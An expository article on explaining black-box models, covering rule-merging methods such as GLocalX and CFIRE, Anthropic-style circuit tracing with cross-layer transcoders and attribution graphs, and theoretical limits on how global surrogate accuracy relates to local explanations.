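| Adult Income, random forest | 90.2% (10) | 95.9% (926) | 93.5% (26) | 87.6% |
| Adult Income, support vector machine | 86.5% (10) | 87.5% (2,956) | 85.4% (24) | 85.4% |
| Compas, neural network | 75.9% (3) | 78.9% (1,014) | 78.0% (30) | 62.7% |
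| Compas, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 90.6% (452) | 88.6% (30) | 65.8% |
| Compas, support vector machine | 86.0% (6) | 87.5% (824) | 85.0% (30) | 69.6% |
| Diva, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 85.3% (976) | 83.6% (28) | 79.4% |
| German credit, random forest | 78.6% (2) | 83.0% (76) | 79.6% (28) | 76.6% |

The full tree was more faithful than GLocalX in seven of the eight cases, but it had hundreds of rules, too many for a person to read. The depth-four tree is the fairer comparison. It was more faithful than GLocalX in four cases and less faithful in the other four, and its average fidelity was 85.6%, compared with 85.1% for GLocalX.

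GLocalX's clearest advantage is that it produces fewer rules, although the reported counts probably exaggerate the difference. A binary tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves, and so at most 16 rules, but the table lists 24 to 30 for these trees. All the reported tree sizes are even, as they would be if Setzu and colleagues counted every node in a binary tree except the root. In that case, the depth-four trees had only 13 to 16 rules each.

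Some of the fidelity scores may also be less impressive than they look. For all three black-box models on Adult Income, the unmerged rules had exactly the same fidelity as GLocalX*, a variant that merges rules without access to the original data. Two such different rule sets would match exactly if both gave everyone the same label. If so, GLocalX beat a constant label by only 1.1 to 3.2 points on this dataset.

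Keeping more merged rules did not improve fidelity. For the neural network trained on Adult Income, GLocalX had a fidelity of 87.2% with 53 rules and 90.9% with three. Setzu and colleagues suggest that the method keeps some poor rules because they happened to do well on a single batch.

### CFIRE: rules restricted to the important features

GLocalX needs local explanations that are already rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from feature weights, which methods such as LIME and SHAP provide. It counts a feature as important for a prediction if the feature has more than 1% of the total absolute weight. It then looks for sets of features that are often important together for inputs with the same predicted label.

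Suppose four refused applicants have the important features {income, loan}, {income, loan}, {income, loan, age} and {income, age}. If a set has to appear in at least two explanations, five sets qualify:

| Set | Explanations containing it | Closed? |
|---|---|---|
| {income} | 4 | Yes |
| {loan} | 3 | No |
| {age} | 2 | No |
| {income, loan} | 3 | Yes |
| {income, age} | 2 | Yes |

A set of features is closed if adding any other feature would reduce the number of explanations that contain the set. The set {loan} is not closed, because every explanation that includes loan also includes income. CFIRE uses only closed sets, which can greatly reduce the number of sets without losing information about which features occur together. In the experiments, a set had to appear in at least 1% of the explanations for its class.

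For each closed set, CFIRE takes the inputs whose explanations contain it and draws the smallest box around them, using only the features in that set. If the box also contains too many inputs with other labels, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. CFIRE then selects boxes greedily until they cover the inputs of the class, much as SP-LIME selects explanations to cover features. Each box is a rule such as "if income is between 20 and 45 and loan is between 50 and 90, refuse".

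Each box ends where the data end, so the rules don't extend to untested values, whereas GLocalX's rules can when it drops a condition. But a new input just outside every box gets no explanation. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that coverage needs improvement on tasks with more than two classes.

CFIRE was tested on 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks of similar accuracy for each. Equally accurate models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so a good result on one network might not hold for another. CFIRE produced adequate rules for all but 13 of the 700 networks, meaning at least one rule for every class and better-than-chance precision. Precision here is the share of covered inputs for which the rules give the same label as the black-box model. Anchors failed on 564 networks when limited to the same number of rules. Without that limit it failed on only 65, but it needed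 2.2 times as many rules on average.

F1 scores, which fall when rules are wrong or leave inputs uncovered, varied little between networks trained on the same data. Their standard deviation was at most 0.05 in most cases, so CFIRE fits most of these networks about equally well. This doesn't show that its rules capture the different reasons behind the networks' predictions, because fidelity depends only on the labels.

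### The effect of the local explainer

Müller and colleagues ran CFIRE with three local explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values from altered copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients between a reference input and the explained one, so it needs access to more than the network's inputs and outputs. For each network, they kept the rule set that was most accurate on the data used to build the rules. The table compares this approach with using the same explainer for every network.

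| Explainer | Networks without adequate rules | F1, wine data | F1, ionosphere data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 95 of 700 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 50 of 700 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 26 of 700 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Most accurate of the three | 13 of 700 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

No explainer was best in every case. On the ionosphere data, the rules built from KernelSHAP were adequate for just one of the 50 networks, even though their average F1 was 0.74. LIME's rules had a much higher F1 but were adequate for only 29 networks, compared with 43 when CFIRE could choose among the three explainers.

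Rule sets for the same network can have similar scores but quite different rules. Müller and colleagues show two such sets for a network that predicts whether a person donated blood during a certain period. The rules built from LIME use the recency of the last donation to identify donors, while those built from Integrated Gradients use it to identify non-donors. The two sets had F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895, respectively.

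Merged rules can also fail to preserve the local explanations they were built from. Müller and colleagues measured the share of features in an applicable rule that the local explainer had also marked as important for the same input. On one breast cancer dataset, this share averaged 98% for Integrated Gradients but only 31% for LIME.

### Whether merging is better than fitting one rule set directly

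The GLocalX results support merging the local rules over simply pooling them. On Compas, merging raised fidelity by 13 to 21 points while using only three to six rules. The results give much weaker support for merging over fitting a global model directly to the black box, since a depth-four decision tree was about as faithful and needs no local explanations.

A direct fit also needs fewer queries to the black-box model. The tree needs one label for each row, which is 6,837 for Adult Income, while LORE needs labels for a whole neighbourhood around each row. If each neighbourhood had 1,000 records, that would be almost seven million queries. Giving the tree those extra records would make the comparison fairer and might raise the tree's fidelity. Explaining fewer inputs would reduce the computation needed for merging. When Setzu and colleagues gave GLocalX random subsets of the local rules,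 fidelity fell only slightly, which suggests that many of the explanations were unnecessary.

The CFIRE study doesn't settle the question, because it compares CFIRE with Anchors and CEGA, another method that builds rules from local explanations. Neither study tested Trepan or MUSE, the direct methods designed to imitate a black-box model.

Merging is easier to justify when the analyst can't query the model or see its data. For example, a bank might publish explanations of individual decisions but keep everything else private. GLocalX* needs only the local rules and an estimate of how the features are distributed. Its fidelity was 0.3 to 3.2 points lower than that of GLocalX with the original data. If the bank does allow queries, an analyst could draw artificial applicants from the same estimated distribution, label them with the model and fit a tree directly.

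*Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) builds one readable global model that agrees with local explanations of what would have to change for a different outcome. This addresses the problem of equally faithful trees that give an applicant different advice. But according to the paper, such a model is still a proxy and may not fully reproduce the black-box model's reasoning.

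As Setzu and colleagues acknowledge, the merged rule for an input can also be less accurate than the local rule it replaced. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 45 who asks for 55 satisfies neither of the original approval rules, but the merged rule wrongly predicts approval. An analyst who still has the local rules can use the merged set for an overview and return to the local rule when an applicant asks about their own case.

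## Replacement models and attribution graphs in language models

Circuit tracing explains a language model's output on one prompt, using the same two steps as reading one path through a surrogate tree. Researchers first train an approximation of the model that works for any text, then simplify it for that prompt. Circuit tracing isn't a black-box method, because researchers have to record what the model's layers compute.

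Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the method and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

Both models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Each layer typically has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that later layers take as input.

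The MLP's neurons are hard to use as the units of an explanation because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

### Training a replacement for the feed-forward layers

A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP. It takes the same input and predicts the MLP's output. It has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

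Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

where E_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The predicted MLP output is

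ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} · a_k, with the sum running over the layers k from 1 to ℓ

where D_{k→ℓ} contains the weights from features in layer k to the output of layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and measures how far the predictions are from the true MLP outputs y_ℓ. The second runs over features, where d_i denotes all the output weights of feature i. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

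The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model is a global surrogate that keeps the original attention layers but replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction. For the research model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy tokens, on which agreement would probably be higher. The figure of about 50%, which the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites, is therefore not an agreement rate for ordinary text.

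Agreement can be this low even if each layer is fairly accurate, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. If each of the research model's 17 MLPs had an independent 4% chance of causing a different final token, the two models would agree only half the time (0.96¹⁷ = 0.50). *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model. Replacing only the late layers had little effect, but performance fell when the replacement covered all layers and all parts of the image.

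### An exact copy for one prompt

The replacement model is a weak global model, and on half of these test cases it would explain the wrong output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one. They fix these patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream. Then, at every layer and token, they add an error term to the transcoder's prediction:

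e = y − ŷ

Since ŷ + e = y, every layer receives the same input as in the original model, and the final output is identical.

A transcoder that always predicted zero would also give an exact match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The constant surrogate that reproduces a black-box model at one input has the same flaw. To address this, Ameisen and colleagues keep the error terms visible in the explanation, measure how much depends on them, and test the explanation on the original model.

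Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors also makes the direct effects between features linear. The effect of a source s on a target feature t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The effects on a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one earlier feature, 1 from another, −0.5 from a third and 0.5 from error terms. Its input is then 4, and the researcher knows where each part came from. LIME has to estimate its weights from altered copies of the input, but here the researcher can compute each effect directly.

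The nodes of an attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Its edges are the direct effects between them. Error terms have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one.

### From the full graph to a readable one

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues give the research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with the single token "DAG". Even a prompt this short can produce a graph with millions of edges, so they prune it.

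To decide what to keep, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 adds 0.1 to the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune edges similarly with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

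They report the effect of other thresholds for a similar prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA". Completeness is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Influence threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
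| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then group similar features by hand. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so the researchers put the three in one group. The finished diagram has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym also raise the probability of "DAG".

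"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

### How much depends on the error terms

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms. Errors accumulate along a path. Suppose the output depends on one feature. That feature gets 80% of its input from a second feature, which gets 80% of its input from the prompt. If error terms supply the rest, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

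For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output started at error terms. Completeness was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37. The scores use absolute values, so two large errors that cancelled each other would both count in full. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how much the output would change without the error terms.

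*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Unusual text can make a graph useless. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

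### Testing the graphs on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which might compute the same output differently from the original model even when the graph has few error terms. To test a graph, researchers change a group of features, calculate how this would alter the MLP outputs, and put the altered outputs into the original model.

For the "DAG" prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activations in turn. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as expected from the graph. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". Reversing the single feature for the letter A had little effect on the output until they made the change five times as strong.

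A more demanding test replaces an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained one path from "Dallas" through Texas features to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento".

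Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, reproduced this on Gemma 2, a much smaller model from Google. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength.

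Some results only partly match expectations. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect they measured in the original model. Part of this agreement may be automatic, because they held the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects up to that layer have to match the graph. Effects on later layers and on the final output are more informative. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests can't detect effects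 that work by changing attention.

Making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects in the next few layers than for a long chain of effects.

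A transcoder that makes graphs easier to read can also hide part of the mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph omits that reinforcement.

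### What fixed attention leaves unexplained

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, how the model selected that word, because it treats the attention pattern as given. In simpler models, attention finds the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt".

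The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph traced the answer to a feature active after option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. They defend the approach on the grounds that fixing attention makes the effects between features exact and linear, and that they chose case studies in which attention wasn't the crucial step. A user with a new prompt may not know beforehand whether attention is crucial to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

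Later tools address part of the problem. Hanna and colleagues cite work that adds features for attention. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, now includes a version from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that also traces attention.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains an output. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The graph may therefore lack a feature needed to explain why the model answers a question about a name. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

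### From one prompt to many

Graphs for different prompts use the same set of features, but each graph has its own attention patterns and error terms, so its edges apply only to its own prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, call the graphs "execution traces" in their review of circuit tracing. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

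The transcoder does have weights that are the same for every prompt. The direct connection from feature s to feature t, without attention, is

V_st = (sum of the output weights of s over the layers before t) · (input weights of t)

These weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, so the connection has no effect on real text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

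Their partial remedy multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

V_st · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. Suppose two features with a weight of 5 are never active together. Their adjusted weight is 0. If two others have a weight of only 0.5, but the source has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, their adjusted weight is 1. The adjustment made many more of the connections interpretable. However, it also gives 0 to a feature that always prevents another from becoming active, although that effect is real.

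The unadjusted weights were easier to read when Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to one task. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the connections then made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were connected to features for sums ending in 5.

Outside arithmetic, the same concept can involve different features in different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Features also tended to be more specific in larger transcoders, so a larger transcoder can make graphs harder to compare even if it reproduces the model more accurately.

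Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list merging graphs from many prompts as an open problem, and Hanna and colleagues write that it is "still unknown" how to combine them into one mechanism for a task. Averaging the edges could cancel opposite effects, as it does with other local explanations. Matching nodes across graphs is also difficult while people have to group them by hand.

Recent work has concentrated on automating this grouping:

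- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond across several prompts. As a control, it compares interventions on these groups with interventions on random features from the same layers.
- *ADAG* (2026) clusters features automatically and writes a description of each cluster.
- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the nodes. Its tests cover only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignores each feature's layer and position in the prompt.

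*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to produce a compact graph for each sentence. These graphs cover more of a response than a single-token graph does, but they still describe one response rather than a mechanism shared by many prompts.

### Replications and alternatives to transcoders

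Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers have to do it only once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. Individual graphs take far less time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced models with up to 14 billion parameters in at most a minute or two per graph, considering only the 7,500 most influential features.

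Several groups have reproduced the method on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave higher replacement scores than separate transcoders for each layer, even with the same number of parameters. They also trained GPT-2's transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This made the replacement model a more faithful global surrogate, reducing the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it didn't make the explanations of single prompts more complete. The graphs' average replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

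Replications have also raised doubts about whether transcoders divide the computation as the original model does. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder produced interpretable features, but many of them responded only to a narrow range of years, which differed from the account in an earlier study of the same behaviour. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition show features that resemble entries in a lookup table. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not require the transcoder to preserve such geometric structure.

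Researchers can instead trace the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures of interpretability and completeness, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Haiku team's case studies using neurons and got similar results. Tracing neurons requires no trained approximation of the MLPs, so researchers have no reconstruction errors to add back. They still have to simplify the model's nonlinear steps for each prompt, and neurons tend to be harder to label than transcoder features.

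## What accuracy over all inputs guarantees about one prediction

An analyst who gives an applicant a rule from a global surrogate usually knows only how accurate the surrogate is on average. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, though not the reverse. This is true if global fidelity means a small error at every input. But most fidelity scores are averages, which can hide large errors in a small group. A surrogate tree could match a bank's model on 98% of applicants and disagree with it on every member of a group that makes up the other 2%.

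### How far the average error limits the local error

Let e be the surrogate's mean squared error over all inputs, and let N be a neighbourhood that contains a share p of them. Squared errors outside N can't be negative, so

e ≥ p · (mean squared error inside N)

and the error inside N is at most e/p. Knowing only e and p, we can't do better, because all of the error may lie inside N. This happens in the bank example. If a wrong label counts as an error of 1, then e = p = 0.02, and the bound of 1 is exactly the error in that group.

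For the black-box model x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the window from 0.7 to 0.9 has p = 0.1, so the bound is ten times the average error.

| Surrogate | Average error e | Bound e/p | Error from 0.7 to 0.9 | Largest error in any window this wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.089 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| One line per half | 0.0056 | 0.056 | 0.0013 | 0.015 |

The actual errors are well below the bounds because both surrogates spread their errors over the whole interval. An analyst who can't plot the black-box model can find this out only by testing the surrogate in the window.

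The same bound applies to labels, with e as the share of inputs on which the two models disagree. Trepan's tree for heart disease disagreed with the network on 5.9% of patients. In a group containing 10% of patients, the tree and the network could disagree on up to 59% of the group. In a group containing 5%, the bound exceeds 100%, so they could disagree on every patient.

For most applicants, the error is smaller than the bound. If we divide the inputs into ten windows of equal probability, their errors average e, so at most one window can reach 10e. A low average error is therefore good evidence about a randomly chosen applicant, but much weaker evidence about an unusual one.

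### Accurate values with the wrong slopes

A surrogate can be accurate at every input and still give a wrong explanation, if the explanation is a slope. Suppose the black-box model is

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(200x)

and the surrogate is g(x) = x. The two never differ by more than 0.01, and the mean squared error is about 0.00005. But the slope of f is 1 + 2cos(200x), which runs from −1 to 3, while the surrogate's slope is always 1. For about a third of inputs, the slope of f is negative, so a tiny increase in x lowers the output. A local fidelity test wouldn't reveal this, because the squared error is at most 0.0001 in every neighbourhood.

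The surrogate still predicts larger changes reliably. If g is within d of f everywhere, it predicts the change in output between any two inputs to within 2d. Here, raising x by 0.5 must raise the output by between 0.48 and 0.52. A surrogate whose slope is wrong at an applicant's exact income may therefore still give a good estimate of the effect of earning 20,000 more.

To guarantee the slope itself, we also need a limit on how sharply f can bend. Suppose the slope of f changes by at most M per unit of x, and a line stays within d of f from x − h to x + h. Comparing the changes in f and in the line across that interval gives

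error in the slope at x ≤ d/h + M·h/2

For x², M is 2, so with d = 0.01 and h = 0.1 the slope is wrong by at most 0.2. For the function with the sine term, M is 400, and even the best choice of h gives an error bound of 2.8, so the slope might have the wrong sign.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. It starts with a class of functions that might be the black-box model and keeps those that make the right prediction at x. It then keeps only those that also have the same explanation at x. The explanation is "informative" if this last step reduces the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit random noise.

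A gradient is not informative for the class of all differentiable functions, because a function can have any slope at x and still take almost any values elsewhere. Gradients become informative when the class contains only functions with small slopes and low curvature. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP values and Anchors' rules, which are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow trees.

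This definition is demanding because it depends on what one explanation reveals about the whole function. An applicant may only want to know what happens near their own case. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest stating a region around x in which the explanation holds, which suits this purpose. They also doubt that local explanations in their current form could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act.

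### From local accuracy to global accuracy

A set of accurate local models does guarantee an accurate global one, if the regions cover the whole input space. Suppose each local model g_k is within d of f everywhere in its region R_k. Blend them with weights w_k(x) that are never negative, add up to 1, and are zero outside R_k. Then

|Σ w_k(x)·g_k(x) − f(x)| = |Σ w_k(x)·(g_k(x) − f(x))|
≤ Σ w_k(x)·|g_k(x) − f(x)| ≤ d

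The first line uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. The second holds because every model with nonzero weight at x is within d of f at x.

The condition on the weights matters in practice. The logistic weights that blended the two lines for x² never reach zero. At x = 0.2, the left-hand line is wrong by 0.41 but has a weight of 0.12, so the blend is wrong by 0.054, compared with 0.007 for the right-hand line alone. Letting each model's weight fall to zero at the edge of its region would prevent this, provided that the regions overlap and each model is accurate throughout its own region.

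The proof places no limit on the number of regions. If every feature runs from 0 to 1 and each local model is accurate in a cell of side 0.1, covering the space takes 1,000 cells for three features and ten billion for ten. A linear model with ten features has eleven coefficients, including the intercept, so the second surrogate would contain 110 billion numbers. Halving the side of every cell improves accuracy but, with ten features, multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

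The e/p bound is also weak when there are ten billion cells. If the inputs are spread evenly across them, each cell has p = 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound on its error is ten billion times the average error.

Real models can need far fewer regions. A cell can span the full range of any feature that f ignores or whose effect is linear and independent of the other features. Real inputs also occupy only a small part of the space. A dataset with a million rows can occupy at most a million of the ten billion cells, and a surrogate could cover only those. It would then have no model for a new applicant who falls in an empty cell.

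### Testing explanations on real inputs

So far, we have assumed that the neighbourhood is part of the input distribution. LIME and similar methods instead test a surrogate on altered copies of the input being explained, and these may be unlike any real input. In that case, global fidelity guarantees nothing about local fidelity, even if the average error over real inputs is zero.

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two features. The black-box model is x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is zero in all the data, so the surrogate g = x₁ is exact on every real input. But if we make copies of the origin and add standard normal noise to both features, the surrogate's mean squared error on those copies is 3β², which can be as large as we like. A linear model fitted to the black box's outputs on the same copies has a slope of 1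 − β for x₁. With β = 5, the explanation would be that raising x₁ by one lowers the output by four, although on real inputs it raises the output by one.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues propose mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity takes the explanation of a real input and tests it on altered copies nearby. The mirrored version tests explanations of nearby altered copies on the real input:

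MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²], with x drawn from the data and x′ from a neighbourhood of x

Here g_x′ is the surrogate that explains x′. If the model is x² and each explanation is a tangent line, the error at x is the fourth power of the distance between x and x′. If that distance is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, the MNF is 0.0003. Doubling the standard deviation multiplies the MNF by 16.

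The measure also has drawbacks. In a sparse part of the data, the nearest real inputs may be some distance away, so an explanation fitted for low MNF may describe a nearby denser region instead. Li and colleagues point out that this could matter in medical diagnosis, where rare cases can be the important ones. The measure also can't separate correlated features, such as income and home ownership in the bank's data. If a third feature, x₃, always equals x₁ in the data, then x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ all have perfect MNF, although the black-box model uses only x₁.

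### Whether explanations hold for new inputs

Li and colleagues use MNF to prove two bounds. One concerns methods such as MAPLE, which fit every explanation to the same limited set of inputs and can therefore overfit. (LIME can always generate more copies.) Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound is

MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the inputs used for fitting + ρ · C

where C is the complexity of the simple local models, which typically shrinks as 1/√m for m inputs. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all identical and √m if they are all separate.

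In a simplified case, Li and colleagues find that ρ is 1/√q when every neighbourhood covers a share q of the inputs. With m = 10,000 and C = 0.01, the complexity term is 0.01 if each neighbourhood covers all the inputs. It rises to 0.1 if each covers 1% of them, which is what we would expect from fitting a model to the 100 inputs in one neighbourhood. If each covers a single input, the term is 1 and the bound is useless for outputs between 0 and 1. Narrower neighbourhoods make f easier to approximate but leave less data to check the approximation.

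Fixed regions have a similar drawback. If m inputs are divided equally among K regions, the complexity grows as √(K/m). For a thousand regions and 100,000 inputs, √(K/m) is 0.1. With ten billion regions, it would take a trillion inputs to get the same value.

The other bound limits the error of the black-box model f on the true labels. On new data, this error is at most four times the training error, plus multiples of the MNF on new and training data, plus a complexity term. So f is less likely to have overfitted if simple models can explain it accurately over wide neighbourhoods. This does not guarantee that the explanation for any particular person is correct.

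In tests with neural networks on several public datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 and MNF did not rise sharply. In most of their plots, wider neighbourhoods also reduced the gap between the error on new inputs and the error on inputs used for fitting. For images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, which would make the bounds trivial. The bound on explanations is also an average over inputs, so like the average error e, it can be low even when the explanations for a small group are poor.

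### Why one explanation can't suit every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to f. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least

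min over g in G of max over x of |f(x) − g(x)|

which is the smallest worst-case error that any model in the readable class G can achieve. (The theorem also covers other measures of error.)

For x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at −1, 0 and 1. Every line is therefore off by at least 0.5 somewhere on the interval. The tangent at 0.8 is nearly exact close to that point but off by 3.24 at −1.

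The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Han and colleagues prove it by finding the input where the explanation is worst and building a neighbourhood that includes that input. The neighbourhood may have to cover most of the input space, so the theorem doesn't count against an explanation used only near x. It also doesn't apply if f belongs to G, since one explanation can then be exact everywhere.

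Even then, two methods can return different numbers. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, a method that adds noise to the input finds the slope, 3. A method that compares the input with zero finds the contribution, 6. Both are correct, but they measure different things. For f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the second method fails. It would report no influence because the output is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

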